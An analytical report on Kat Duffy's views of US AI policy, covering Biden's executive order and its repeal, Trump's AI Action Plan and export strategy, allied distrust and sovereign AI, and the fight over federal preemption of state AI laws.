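# Kat Duffy on US federal and state AI policy under Biden and Trump

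## Biden's 2023 AI order and its repeal

Kat Duffy is senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank. She also directs LEAD AI, the CFR program that studies how governments and companies deploy AI and how this affects foreign policy. She trained in law. Before joining CFR in 2023, she worked at the State Department and in nonprofits, where she oversaw more than $100 million in aid and philanthropy for democracy and rights programs, with a focus on digital rights, according to her CFR staff biography, *Kat Duffy*. She also sat for five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies handle government demands for user data or content removal.

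President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Congress had passed no general AI law, and it passed none during the rest of Biden's term, so the order became the center of federal AI policy. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to the White House, and signed a replacement three days later.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds only the executive branch, as CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, noted when Biden's came out. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to private companies as well as public bodies. A president who wants an order to reach private firms must use a power that Congress has already granted by statute, and the next president can revoke the order without asking Congress. An order also doesn't normally override state law. Overriding state law with federal law,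 known as federal preemption, requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule. Federal courts have historically been skeptical of presidents who try to preempt state law alone, according to the Platte Institute's *Research Note*.

### What the order set up

Most of Biden's AI order assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one part applied directly to companies. It required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government demand information from industry. The requirement covered models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

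According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, a company had to notify the government before training began, then report how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Finally, it had to share the results of its risk evaluations and its red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Operators of large computing clusters also had reporting duties. These rules did not require companies to adopt good safety practices, and the order gave officials no power to block a release.

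The Commerce Department did not propose a standing rule with specific reporting requirements for developers and cloud providers until September 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidelines on managing AI risk. The AI Safety Institute developed alongside this work. According to CEPA, Vice President Kamala Harris announced it at a summit in Britain on November 1, 2023. The institute worked with companies to test advanced models for risks such as making biological weapons easier to design. Biden's order did not itself create the institute, so revoking the order would not abolish it.

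The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, set the main rules for the government's own use of AI in Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. The memo required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards to any system that could affect people's rights or safety. OMB issued a companion memo on buying AI that autumn.

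M-24-10 only partly covered the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Biden addressed them in a national security memorandum in October 2024. The annotated text from CNAS (2024) shows that it carried out an instruction in section 4.8 of the order. The memorandum told national security agencies to run pilot projects with frontier models, the most capable at the time. It also made the AI Safety Institute the industry's "primary port of contact" in government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*.

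### Duffy on whether Washington could lead

Duffy's only known direct comment on the order comes from *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, the February 13, 2024, episode of the CFR podcast The President's Inbox. The host, James M. Lindsay, asked whether the US government had the capacity to lead on rules for AI.

Duffy spent about a sentence on the order in the transcript, which the Council on Foreign Relations published under the same title. She described it as an attempt to put constraints and guardrails around AI development, and listed it alongside import and export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. In her view, all of this left the country in "limbo." China regulated its models strongly and Europe had a long record of digital rules built around rights and risk, while the United States had never passed a federal privacy law.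 She did not discuss the order's provisions or say whether they were good.

Duffy's larger complaint was that, in the absence of a law, AI was governed by the companies' own internal governance, because private money had paid for the current generation of systems. Corporate governance exists "to manage investor risk," and she thought it unsuited to managing risks to society, and possibly hostile to that aim. When Lindsay raised the libertarian case for leaving the problem to the market, Duffy pointed to market failures. Companies will not invest where they see no strong return, which leaves out, for instance, speakers of languages with little presence online, and AI can spread existing bias at scale. She thought government should find and fill those gaps, using incentives as well as regulation and executive orders.

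At a recent hearing on online safety, senators had told technology executives that Congress could not pass laws because the companies kept blocking them. Duffy called this a "self-own." If Congress would not legislate, the work fell to the executive branch, and she thought two Supreme Court cases could weaken its authority.

The first case concerned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Duffy argued that if Congress passed an AI act and Chevron was gone, every dispute over the act's meaning would go to the lower courts, which move more slowly than Congress and would contradict one another, so businesses would not know what the law was. The other case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned jawboning, in which the government uses pressure to coerce a private company, here over social media posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.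 A district judge had barred many agencies from contacting the platforms on a range of topics. The Supreme Court had put that ruling on hold, but Duffy had heard that officials were still behaving as if it applied. She worried that the same caution would spread to AI, where the government needs to talk to companies to understand what they are building.

The Court decided both cases in June 2024. It overruled Chevron, and in *Murthy* it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, which left the line between persuasion and coercion about as unclear as Duffy had found it. Her Chevron argument was mostly about a hypothetical AI statute, and because Congress had not passed one, judges had less to take over from agencies. But the argument also had some force for Biden's order. The order's reporting duty rested on a Cold War production law that predated language models, and a company that wanted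 to challenge this use of the law probably had better odds after Chevron was overruled.

Duffy still told Lindsay that the United States could play "an incredibly important role." She rejected the "false dichotomy" between guardrails and innovation, saying that boundaries can push people to be creative in other ways, make investment more efficient and let developers move faster. She gave no example of an AI rule that had done this, and earlier in the conversation she had granted that many people see Europe's requirements as barriers to innovation. She called that a "healthy tension." Her claim that boundaries can help innovation is plausible for some rules, such as shared testing standards, and harder to believe of others.

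### The repeal, step by step

Trump campaigned on repealing the order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it on the ground that it hindered innovation, TechCentral reported. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded some 70 other orders, by the count of the law firm Mintz (2025). That week, he left in place Biden's separate order on building data centers, which was only days old, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI EO, Shifts Development to Private Sector*.

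On the same day, Trump froze rulemaking across the government. Agencies could not propose new rules, and rules that had not yet taken effect had to wait for review, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*.

Trump's Executive Order 14179 followed on January 23, 2025. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda and White House advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan.

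The order's 180-day deadline applied to the plan, which the administration released one day late, on July 23, 2025. The order called for an immediate review of Biden-era actions, as DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025) points out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025), a blog post of January 24, instead describes a "180-day review" of those actions.

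In April 2025, about ten days after its deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, on using AI, and the companion memo with M-25-22, on buying it. The new memos kept chief AI officers, inventories and minimum safeguards, but applied the safeguards to a single category of "high-impact" AI. A guest on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* described them as a "continued spur" for agencies to use AI, with guardrails still in place but somewhat changed.

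Trump's January order did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The institute appears to have been still testing models that spring, judging by *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) panel that Duffy chaired on May 12. Asked what single policy change they would make, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said he would "massively scale up" the institute, and Adam Segal of CFR said that had been on his list too. Duffy asked Segal how the United States might help allies vet AI systems, but she gave no opinion on the repeal. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept the job of testing models with their developers.

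### Did the repeal change much?

According to the Council on Foreign Relations post, which does not name Duffy as its author, the repeal itself "had little substantive impact" because agencies had "essentially completed" the tasks in Biden's order before he left office.

This view has considerable merit, because revoking an instruction to write a report does not undo a report already written. Mintz called the repeal symbolic "to some degree" for this reason, citing more than 60 studies and other outputs. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the Biden administration reported that agencies had met all their goals except for a few with 2025 deadlines, though this was the administration's assessment of its own work. M-24-10 also survived the revocation because it was OMB's own document, but the order of January 23 ended it.

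But the claim holds only for tasks that can be finished. A duty to report safety tests applies again with each new model, and that duty lost the presidential directive behind it when Trump revoked the order. Commerce's detailed version, still a proposal in September 2024, was the sort of unfinished rule that the freeze stopped. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly expected finished deliverables mostly to survive and saw other kinds of output as more exposed. The group's director, Eric Gastfriend, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had stopped work on Biden's AI policies after the Monday repeal, before Trump issued the second order. It is hard to know how much of the stoppage the repeal caused, since new administrations usually pause their predecessors' projects and this one had also ordered a freeze.

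The repeal removed the order's one direct demand on AI companies but left most of the documents produced under it in place for the next order to review. The post said the administration might keep the parts of Biden's policy that supported American leadership, start afresh, or repeal everything without replacing it. For the OMB memoranda, the outcome was closest to the first option.

### The case against the order, and Duffy's answer

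The Trump administration argued that Biden's order burdened American companies so heavily that it threatened the country's lead in AI, and that parts of it reflected ideological bias. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said at the signing that the new aim was "to dominate and to lead the world in AI," according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025). Industry made a narrower request, asking government to focus on specific risks and work out how existing laws already applied.

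"Burden" seems a strong word for what companies faced in January 2025, since the order made a handful of developers disclose tests, many of which they were running anyway. The argument is stronger as a forecast, because Commerce was preparing a permanent rule and reporting requirements can grow into something heavier. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* quotes an expert who thought that much of Biden's order resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term, which makes it harder to cast the whole document as a break with American practice.

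Duffy has no known public statement on the repeal. Her closest comment came in February 2024, eleven months before Trump acted, when she rejected as a "false dichotomy" the general idea that guardrails slow innovation. She did not address the burdens of Biden's order in particular. In July 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), she credited the administration's plan with "supporting at least some systematic evaluation of frontier model risks." Part of the old reporting channel later returned in voluntary form. Under an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the government asks developers for access to certain frontier models up to thirty days before the models go to trusted partners (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). Four months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Your Students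 Asked About AI. A CFR Expert Answered*, Duffy wrote that Americans were "clamoring for some sort of governance of AI" and that the federal government had yet to take it on.

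## The turn to competitiveness and US leadership abroad

After Trump's January 2025 order made American dominance the aim of federal AI policy, debate in Washington turned from the risks of AI to the contest with China. Duffy agreed that the United States should lead, but she objected to the administration's approach, first over science funding and then over its treatment of other countries.

### Research funding

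In May 2025 Duffy and Sebastian Elbaum, a University of Virginia computer scientist who was CFR's technologist in residence, wrote about the federal budget in *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*. They argued that Republicans were protecting AI research while gutting the other science supported by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities.

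Large AI models depend on distributed computing, fast networks, data management, programming languages and cybersecurity, all of which grew with broad federal support. A budget that spares only funding labeled AI research therefore cuts fields that AI needs. Duffy and Elbaum also expected AI's value to come largely from its use in fields such as chemistry, biology and materials science, where people must know which problems are worth solving. They compared the budget to buying a world-class supercomputer and giving it nothing meaningful to do.

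They didn't expect companies to fill the gap, because companies pursue near-term returns. They cited AI itself as an example. University researchers worked on deep neural networks for decades, while many others dismissed the idea, before it took off about ten years ago. This is good evidence that markets can miss a breakthrough, but weaker evidence about where the next one will come from, since by 2025 the big AI companies employed many of the field's leading researchers and had far more computing power than any university.

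Duffy and Elbaum mistakenly attributed the cuts to the "Big, Beautiful Bill," which the House had passed the week before. That was a reconciliation bill, which deals with taxes and with spending that doesn't need yearly approval, whereas Congress sets NSF's budget in annual appropriations acts. The cuts they described were in Trump's separate budget request for fiscal year 2026, which would have reduced NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while sparing AI and quantum research. Congress rejected the request, and the appropriations law Trump signed in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before. The agency had by then canceled more than a thousand existing grants, so researchers did lose money, but the collapse Duffy and Elbaum had warned of did not happen.

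The essay offered the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power and data, as a model of better spending. NSF had launched it as a pilot in January 2024, on instructions in Biden's AI order. Duffy and Elbaum wrote that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which NAIRR supports, lets thousands of researchers at 200 universities use powerful computers, curated datasets and specialized software for $10 million a year. They compared the center's "efficiency" with the estimated $170 million Meta spent training a single model and the $191 million Google spent on Gemini Ultra.

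These figures aren't directly comparable because the $10 million is a yearly cost for access, while the other two are estimates of what Meta and Google each spent of their own money to train one product once. They also don't measure results, so they can't show which spending was more efficient. Spread evenly, $10 million comes to $50,000 per university per year, which can support a fair amount of applied science but is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The estimated cost of Meta's training run would have funded the program for seventeen years.

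Duffy and Elbaum wanted Congress to guarantee that support. The bipartisan CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent but relied on voluntary contributions from agencies and companies, and the two thought this reliance left the program vulnerable to politics and markets.

### Duffy's verdict on the AI Action Plan

NAIRR outlasted the change of administration. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a list of more than ninety policy recommendations, included an expansion of it. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked seven of its experts to respond to the plan in July 2025, Duffy counted the expansion among the plan's strengths. She also praised the plan's commitments to build up domestic AI capacity, evaluate frontier models, speed up testing through regional centers and prepare workers for the changes ahead.

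Duffy gave more qualified support to full-stack export, which means selling other countries American chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package. She said the idea could prove controversial but would help American companies compete with China's heavily subsidized products. On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed an order to carry out the idea. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages, and officials select which ones get priority status and access to federal loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance.

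The administration's case for this was strategic as well as commercial. According to the plan, as quoted by MeriTalk, the United States should turn its lead in AI into "an enduring global alliance" by exporting the full stack to every country willing to join. Allies would adopt matching export controls so that rivals couldn't get the same technology through a third country. Failure to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error," in a line quoted in the National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*. This was a real change from Biden's approach. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, in a 2025 commentary for the center, described a shift from focusing primarily on restriction to actively promoting American AI overseas.

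Duffy thought the rest of the administration's foreign policy undercut the plan. She wrote that its rhetoric framed even longstanding allies as "mere markets to be captured." The plan called for using American influence in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies, but the State Department had just fired staff, and Duffy said the cuts fell disproportionately on people and offices with technological expertise. The United States had also decided to leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, both of which try to shape how AI develops. Meanwhile, India and the European Union were trying to depend less on foreign technology, whether Chinese or American.

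The staffing point is probably her strongest. Selling AI infrastructure to governments takes diplomats who understand it, and the order put the secretary of state in charge of the group that coordinates the financing. Duffy gave no numbers for the firings, but an expert at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, also worried that cuts to State Department technology staff could weaken the plan's international strategy. The withdrawals matter less directly because the main technical standards for AI come from other organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union, where the United States kept its seat. But Duffy's colleague Michael Horowitz pointed out that even there, countering Chinese influence takes funding and staff, which was at odds with the administration's policies. Horowitz also feared that much of the plan would come to nothing without specified funding,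 and that cuts to research infrastructure would undermine it, much as Duffy and Elbaum had argued in May.

Jonathan Hillman, CFR's senior fellow for geoeconomics, viewed the export program more favorably, as an answer to the Digital Silk Road, China's effort to build digital infrastructure abroad. He wrote that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers have kept winning foreign customers despite security concerns because they provide hardware, software, training and financing together. He wanted fewer agencies involved and a narrower focus on emerging markets, since in some smaller developing economies the Chinese offer is the only one available. His argument limits where Duffy's complaint applies. A government with only a Chinese offer may not much mind American rhetoric if the United States offers affordable terms. India and the EU have other choices, so the tone could do more harm there.

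Sebastian Mallaby, CFR's senior fellow for international economics, objected instead that Trump was pursuing two aims, staying ahead of China and spreading AI through the economy, at the expense of a third, reducing AI's risks. Biden's policy, he wrote, had balanced all three. Mallaby's main evidence was the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These models make AI cheaper to use, but they also reach people who want to make deepfakes or weapons. Mallaby acknowledged that Biden had also avoided this problem.

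Duffy didn't discuss open models in her contribution. Her praise for the plan's model evaluations is compatible with Mallaby's criticism, because testing a model doesn't determine how to respond to the result. Another colleague, Jessica Brandt, noted that it was unclear what would happen if a test showed that a model could cause serious harm.

### Whether partners bought American AI

By early 2026 the administration had changed its approach and was offering to help other countries build "sovereign AI," a loose term for national control over AI models, infrastructure and data. According to Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, the offer amounted to control at the point of use. A partner country could configure a system and decide which rules governed it, but the advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure stayed under American control or came from American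 suppliers. The administration did not promise uninterrupted access, or a way for customers to keep operating if US policy changed.

Pablo Chavez, a former Google policy executive, counted roughly 40 government-backed projects of this kind in about 30 countries in 2024 and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. He thinks many of these governments were hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. The count is good evidence of what governments want but weaker evidence that they are leaving American suppliers, since a "sovereign" project can run on American chips. India, his main example, subsidizes domestic computing and funds models in Indian languages, but US-origin chips and tools remain central to its AI systems.

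In *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, an essay on cloud computing, Duffy (2026) made her own case that trust was eroding. She wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that most AI services run on infrastructure like theirs. As an example of what that dependence could mean, she cited Russia, where the American providers voluntarily stopped taking new customers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By her account, the Treasury Department forced them to drop all their existing ones in June 2024, which left Russian organizations with a patchwork of local substitutes and growing security problems. The Treasury's ban was narrower than she described. It covered IT consulting and design, along with support and cloud services for certain business and engineering software. But it still showed other governments that Washington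 could order American companies to withdraw services that a country's businesses relied on.

Duffy thought the backing of a broad alliance gave the Russia sanctions legitimacy. She argued that under Trump, allies had less faith that Washington would respect such limits. A European minister told her, "We never thought the United States would be a threat." An analyst in the Gulf said a strongman was acceptable as long as he was not erratic.

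Duffy also cited several policy moves. India's central bank approved a pilot for local cloud services in late 2024. The Dutch parliament passed eight motions in March 2025 to reduce reliance on American technology companies, and that July the African Union's legislative body adopted a declaration calling for a sovereign digital future. Most of these are statements of intent or early trials, and India's began before Trump returned to office. Duffy didn't claim they had succeeded. China had spent more than $150 billion on self-sufficiency in chips by 2024 and still hadn't achieved it, and few countries could spend nearly that much. She expected most to settle for a mix of domestic and foreign systems.

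Others reached similar conclusions. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models and hardware with efforts to build their own capacity. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma* (July 2026), Mallaby called total European independence a "pipe dream." He advised European leaders to build up companies that the rest of the industry can't do without, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and use them as leverage in negotiations.

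The administration also adjusted its offer. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented a "national champions" initiative to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the export program, according to the Atlantic Council. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* reports that proposals for the program were due at the end of June and that its design left room for allied firms to supply parts of an American package. Letting allies be suppliers partly addresses Duffy's complaint about treating them as markets, but not the fear of being cut off.

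So the evidence from 2026 supports Duffy's claims about what partners want more than her claims about what they have done. Governments were looking for ways to rely less on the United States, but most kept using American technology. It's also hard to separate Trump's effect from older motives such as industrial policy, privacy and language. Chavez thought any American administration would face some version of the problem, but that trade disputes and strained alliances had made it worse.

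### Testing as a way to win trust

If distrust is the obstacle, better diplomacy and credible testing are two remedies. Duffy had raised testing at the Council on Foreign Relations panel in May 2025, when she asked Adam Segal about helping allies vet AI systems. Segal answered that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shifted attention from whose model scored highest to whose models people around the world used. He said safety, trust and accountability would help persuade foreigners to choose American models, and that the AI Safety Institute gave smaller countries a single office to talk to, so they didn't have to guess whether to call the State Department or the Commerce Department. Jack Clark of Anthropic said government testing also gave his company the confidence to release its models widely.

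Duffy returned to the subject in July 2026, after Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerages fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warned that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They proposed reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. If the body were designed well, they argued, its approval could become a mark of quality for American models in foreign markets, where they compete with cheaper systems built to other standards.

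This is the most concrete proposal for US leadership abroad that carries Duffy's name, but the article only partly resolves one difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues expect the body to become a major target for spies and to produce findings so sensitive that they become national security assets. Foreign governments with seats would want to see those findings. Nguyen and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, with public ratings, confidential reports for the companies and classified details of dangerous capabilities, but they don't specify which tier allies could read. Neither they nor Segal points to a foreign buyer who chose an American system because of its safety tests. Price and financing, which Hillman emphasized, may matter more in many markets.

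### Deployment, China and the "race"

Duffy's program at CFR, LEAD AI, reflects a similar interest in how people use AI after companies build it. *LEAD AI*, the program's page, states that "AI deployment is foreign policy." The idea is that when a government or company buys an AI system, it also decides whose technology it will depend on, who can see its data and what standards the system will follow. Thousands of such purchases can shift influence between countries without a treaty. The program therefore studies what trustworthy use looks like in practice and whether it could set American AI apart from its competitors.

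The claim fits a national bank choosing a cloud provider better than it fits a small firm buying a chatbot, but it does identify something that a count of the best models doesn't show. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) makes a related argument, that power comes from deploying AI at scale with public trust, and adds that China may already be years ahead in deployment. At the May 2025 panel, former congressman Will Hurd had also worried about domestic use, contrasting American teachers' doubts about AI with China's goal of an AI-literate population by 2030.

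In October 2026, Duffy answered a student question about beating China in the AI race on a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) page for teachers. She said nobody agreed on what the race was or where it ended. The administration's policy partly supports her point. The Action Plan described a race with China for global dominance, yet, as CFR's Rush Doshi noted when the plan came out, Trump had just reversed a ban on selling China an advanced Nvidia chip that would help power Chinese models. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese companies from switching to Huawei's chips. Whether these sales count as winning depends on whether the aim is to sell the most technology or to have the best models.

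Duffy also predicted that each country would outcompete the other in some areas and that neither would be "the uncontested victor." CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, surveyed more than 350 experts on a related question, how many actors will be able to build frontier models in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only two or three, while 54 percent expected dozens. An outright winner is easier to imagine if only two or three can build them, especially if one country gets well ahead and uses its AI to improve the next generation faster than its rivals can. Duffy didn't address that possibility in her answer.

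She told the students she was troubled less by China outcompeting the United States than by the fact that "we're losing to ourselves." She didn't list those losses there, but her earlier essays point to cuts to science and the distrust of allies.

Duffy still thought it essential for the United States to lead, so that AI systems around the world reflect due process, accountability and fairness. She argued that technology from authoritarian countries generally isn't designed with those values, and that without them AI makes it easier for governments to control citizens. This reason for American leadership doesn't depend on outcompeting other countries. But a system's country of origin only partly determines how officials use it, since a police force can misuse an American model and a careful agency can put safeguards around a Chinese one. Her argument also depends on the United States upholding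 those values itself, and in her cloud essay earlier that year she had written that American companies' old selling points, due process and freedom from government intrusion, "now look increasingly questionable."

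## State AI laws and federal preemption

Congress passed no general AI law, so state legislatures passed their own laws on hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and eventually frontier models. Republicans in Washington worried that this would create fifty different sets of rules. Starting in May 2025, they tried to override state laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and several drafts of a national standard. By December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law overriding them.

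### The moratorium

The House passed the first attempt to preempt state AI laws in May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill." It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies this as express preemption, in which Congress states that it is displacing state law, so courts don't have to infer preemption from a conflict between state and federal law.

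In the Senate, supporters kept shrinking the proposal. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) recounts that they renamed it a "temporary pause," exempted laws that apply to AI only incidentally, and cut it from ten years to five. They also tied it to new money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet networks. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

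That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to strip it after a compromise collapsed. The lasting objection was that the moratorium would have wiped out targeted state regulation and, as Bullock put it, "replaced it with nothing." Republicans tried again in November through the annual defense bill. By mid-December that effort was failing too, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, and Trump had acted without Congress.

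### Why the December order couldn't cancel state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money not needed for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants, under which a state could keep its money by agreeing not to enforce its AI law during the grant period.

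None of this repealed any state law, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause places federal law above state law but doesn't give that status to a president's instructions to officials. Each part of the order therefore depended on someone other than the president. The task force could sue, but a judge would have to strike the law down. Trump suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but that argument had become harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork from other states. Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and Trump's order applied the BEAD condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

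The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain in a policy statement when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. But such a statement only sets out how an agency interprets a statute, and courts have not had to defer to that interpretation since the Chevron doctrine ended. Trump acknowledged this limit in the order by asking advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

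These efforts have produced little so far. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* reports that the Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1, more than three months late. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law.

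Pressure on states can work even without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state AI law, aimed at discrimination by automated systems, and Trump's order singled it out. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before a judge ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. It's hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered, because Colorado had already postponed its law once before Trump's order and its governor had doubts about it from the start. The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

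### From a framework to a bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes them as nonbinding. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to protect children and communities. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the four-page document "thin on details." Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment had killed the moratorium, had released her own draft bill. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it reflected many of the same priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability.

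On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for only three years, and would not have preempted state laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. It would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

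Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal standards. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would help enforce the standards.

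In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep state rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and states' control over their own purchasing. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senators were meanwhile negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

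The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard could still follow. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first. On November 19, Trahan set out a revised approach, which she called "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws.

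### One standard or many

A national standard makes the most sense for the development of frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and training a different version for each state would be expensive. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for the whole country, with California's legislators deciding what people in Texas can buy. Small companies also have fewer lawyers to track fifty sets of requirements. Some of the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, are national security matters, and federal agencies have classified information about them that states lack. Even Bullock, who thought the moratorium was a bad idea, wrote that frontier development would ideally be mainly a federal responsibility.

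However, Congress may set a weak standard and then leave it unchanged for years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the June draft would turn today's floor into a federal ceiling, so states couldn't respond to new harms while Congress stalled. Congress has gone two decades without passing a general federal privacy law, which gives his concern some weight.

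Bullock argues from history that no one in the 1880s could have worked out which level of government should license electricians and which should regulate power sold across state lines, because long-distance transmission barely existed. Cities regulated electricity first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress brought interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it preempted state laws on rates, routes and services but left most other state aviation law alone. Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law once it knows what federal policy will replace them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the history of earlier technologies.

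A deal looks possible because the two cases mostly concern different laws. The first is strongest for rules on building frontier models, and the second for rules on using AI in places such as hospitals and schools. Bullock also found that the state laws in effect as of November 2025 placed no significant burden on developers. Several states have since adopted overlapping frontier rules, so duplication is now a more realistic complaint, although similar requirements are easier to meet than conflicting ones.

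Trahan's federal floor would answer Carson's objection, but it wouldn't give companies the uniformity they want, because developers would still have to follow any stricter state law. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter. A state law that requires more disclosure but fewer audits than the federal one might be considered stricter or weaker.

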